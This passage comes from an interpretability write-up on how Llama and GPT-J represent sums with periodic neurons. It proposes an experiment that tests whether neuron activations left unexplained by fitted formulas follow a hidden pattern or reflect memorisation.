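Many weak contributions could easily add up to such a part. Suppose each of the roughly 14,000 other neurons in layer 18 adds, on average, 0.0001 to the margin between the logits of 95 and 94. Together they add 1.4, which multiplies the odds of 95 over 94 by about four. Nikankin and colleagues chose their important neurons by patching them one at a time, and a method like theirs would discard these neurons because each contribution is too small to pick out. Results from GPT-J give some support to this picture, since the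 formula fitted neurons with large effects better than neurons with small ones.

A neuron without a label may still follow a simple pattern that the list of rule types doesn't include. For example, the list has no rule for a pair of digits, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. A neuron active only for that pair would respond to 100 of the 10,000 sums, too few to match "the first number ends in 6", which covers 1,000. Haiku has features for such pairs, and in calendar questions, some of Llama's layer-18 neurons combine a remainder of one operand with a remainder of the other.

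The fitted formula for GPT-J has only four periods. Llama's layer 18 also uses periods of 20 and 50, and if GPT-J does the same, adding them to the formula might recover some of the missing quarter. The 8 points lost in Llama came mostly from sums of large operands, which suggests that the analysis missed neurons with long periods. Losing thousands of unrelated small contributions would more likely damage all kinds of sums. Zero ablation can also cause errors by itself.

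Redundant parts add little to the length of an explanation. Yudin's tests suggest that there are several copies of the sum. If those copies all use the same circles, the explanation has to include more directions but needs no new ideas.

The evidence for a short explanation is therefore stronger for some steps than for others. In Llama, it is good for how layer 18 computes remainders, because the neurons fall into groups by period and reversing their signs does the damage that rotation predicts. It is weak for the late layers, where thousands of neurons turn the result into logits and no one has found a common formula for what they write. The case that part of the computation has no short explanation rests mostly on failures to find a pattern, which could also happen because researchers tried the wrong formula.

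### A test for the leftovers

An experiment could separate these possibilities by studying the leftovers themselves. For neuron $n$ and the sum $a+b$, the leftover is the real activation minus the one that the description predicts:

$$e_n(a,b)=h_n(a,b)-\hat h_n(a,b).$$

The experiment would need four versions of the model, all running on the same sums:

1. The neurons have only their predicted activations. If accuracy hardly falls, the leftovers don't matter and the description is good enough.
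2. Each neuron also gets its leftover from a different, randomly chosen sum. If this restores accuracy, the leftovers contain only something common to all sums.
3. Each neuron gets its own leftover for the sum in question, which restores the original model and checks that the set-up works.
4. Each neuron gets a predicted leftover. Researchers fit a second formula to the leftovers on 8,000 of the 10,000 sums and use it on the other 2,000.

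If 36+59 is among the 2,000 and the model recovers 95 with predicted leftovers, then the leftovers follow a pattern that the original description missed. If it recovers 95 only with the real leftovers, then the leftover for 36+59 can't be inferred from those for 36+58, 46+59 or 41+54, at least not with the formula tried, and the model may store something closer to a table entry. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the same method to test the helix on held-back numbers.

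The length of the second formula matters as much as its success. The explanation stays short if adding two more periods brings accuracy on the held-back sums close to 100%, but it is turning into a list if every thousand extra numbers raises accuracy only a little.

Finding a shorter description would settle the question for those neurons, but a failed search would not prove that none exists, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest description of arbitrary data. Researchers could still calibrate the test on small networks where they know the truth. They could train one network on addition modulo 113 with 5% of the answers replaced by random numbers, which it can only memorise. They could train another on correct answers and leave one of its frequencies out of the description. The leftovers of the memorising network have no pattern to find, while those of the other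 network are a simple wave. Running the test on both would show how clearly it tells them apart, and researchers could then check which of them the leftovers in GPT-J and Llama resemble.
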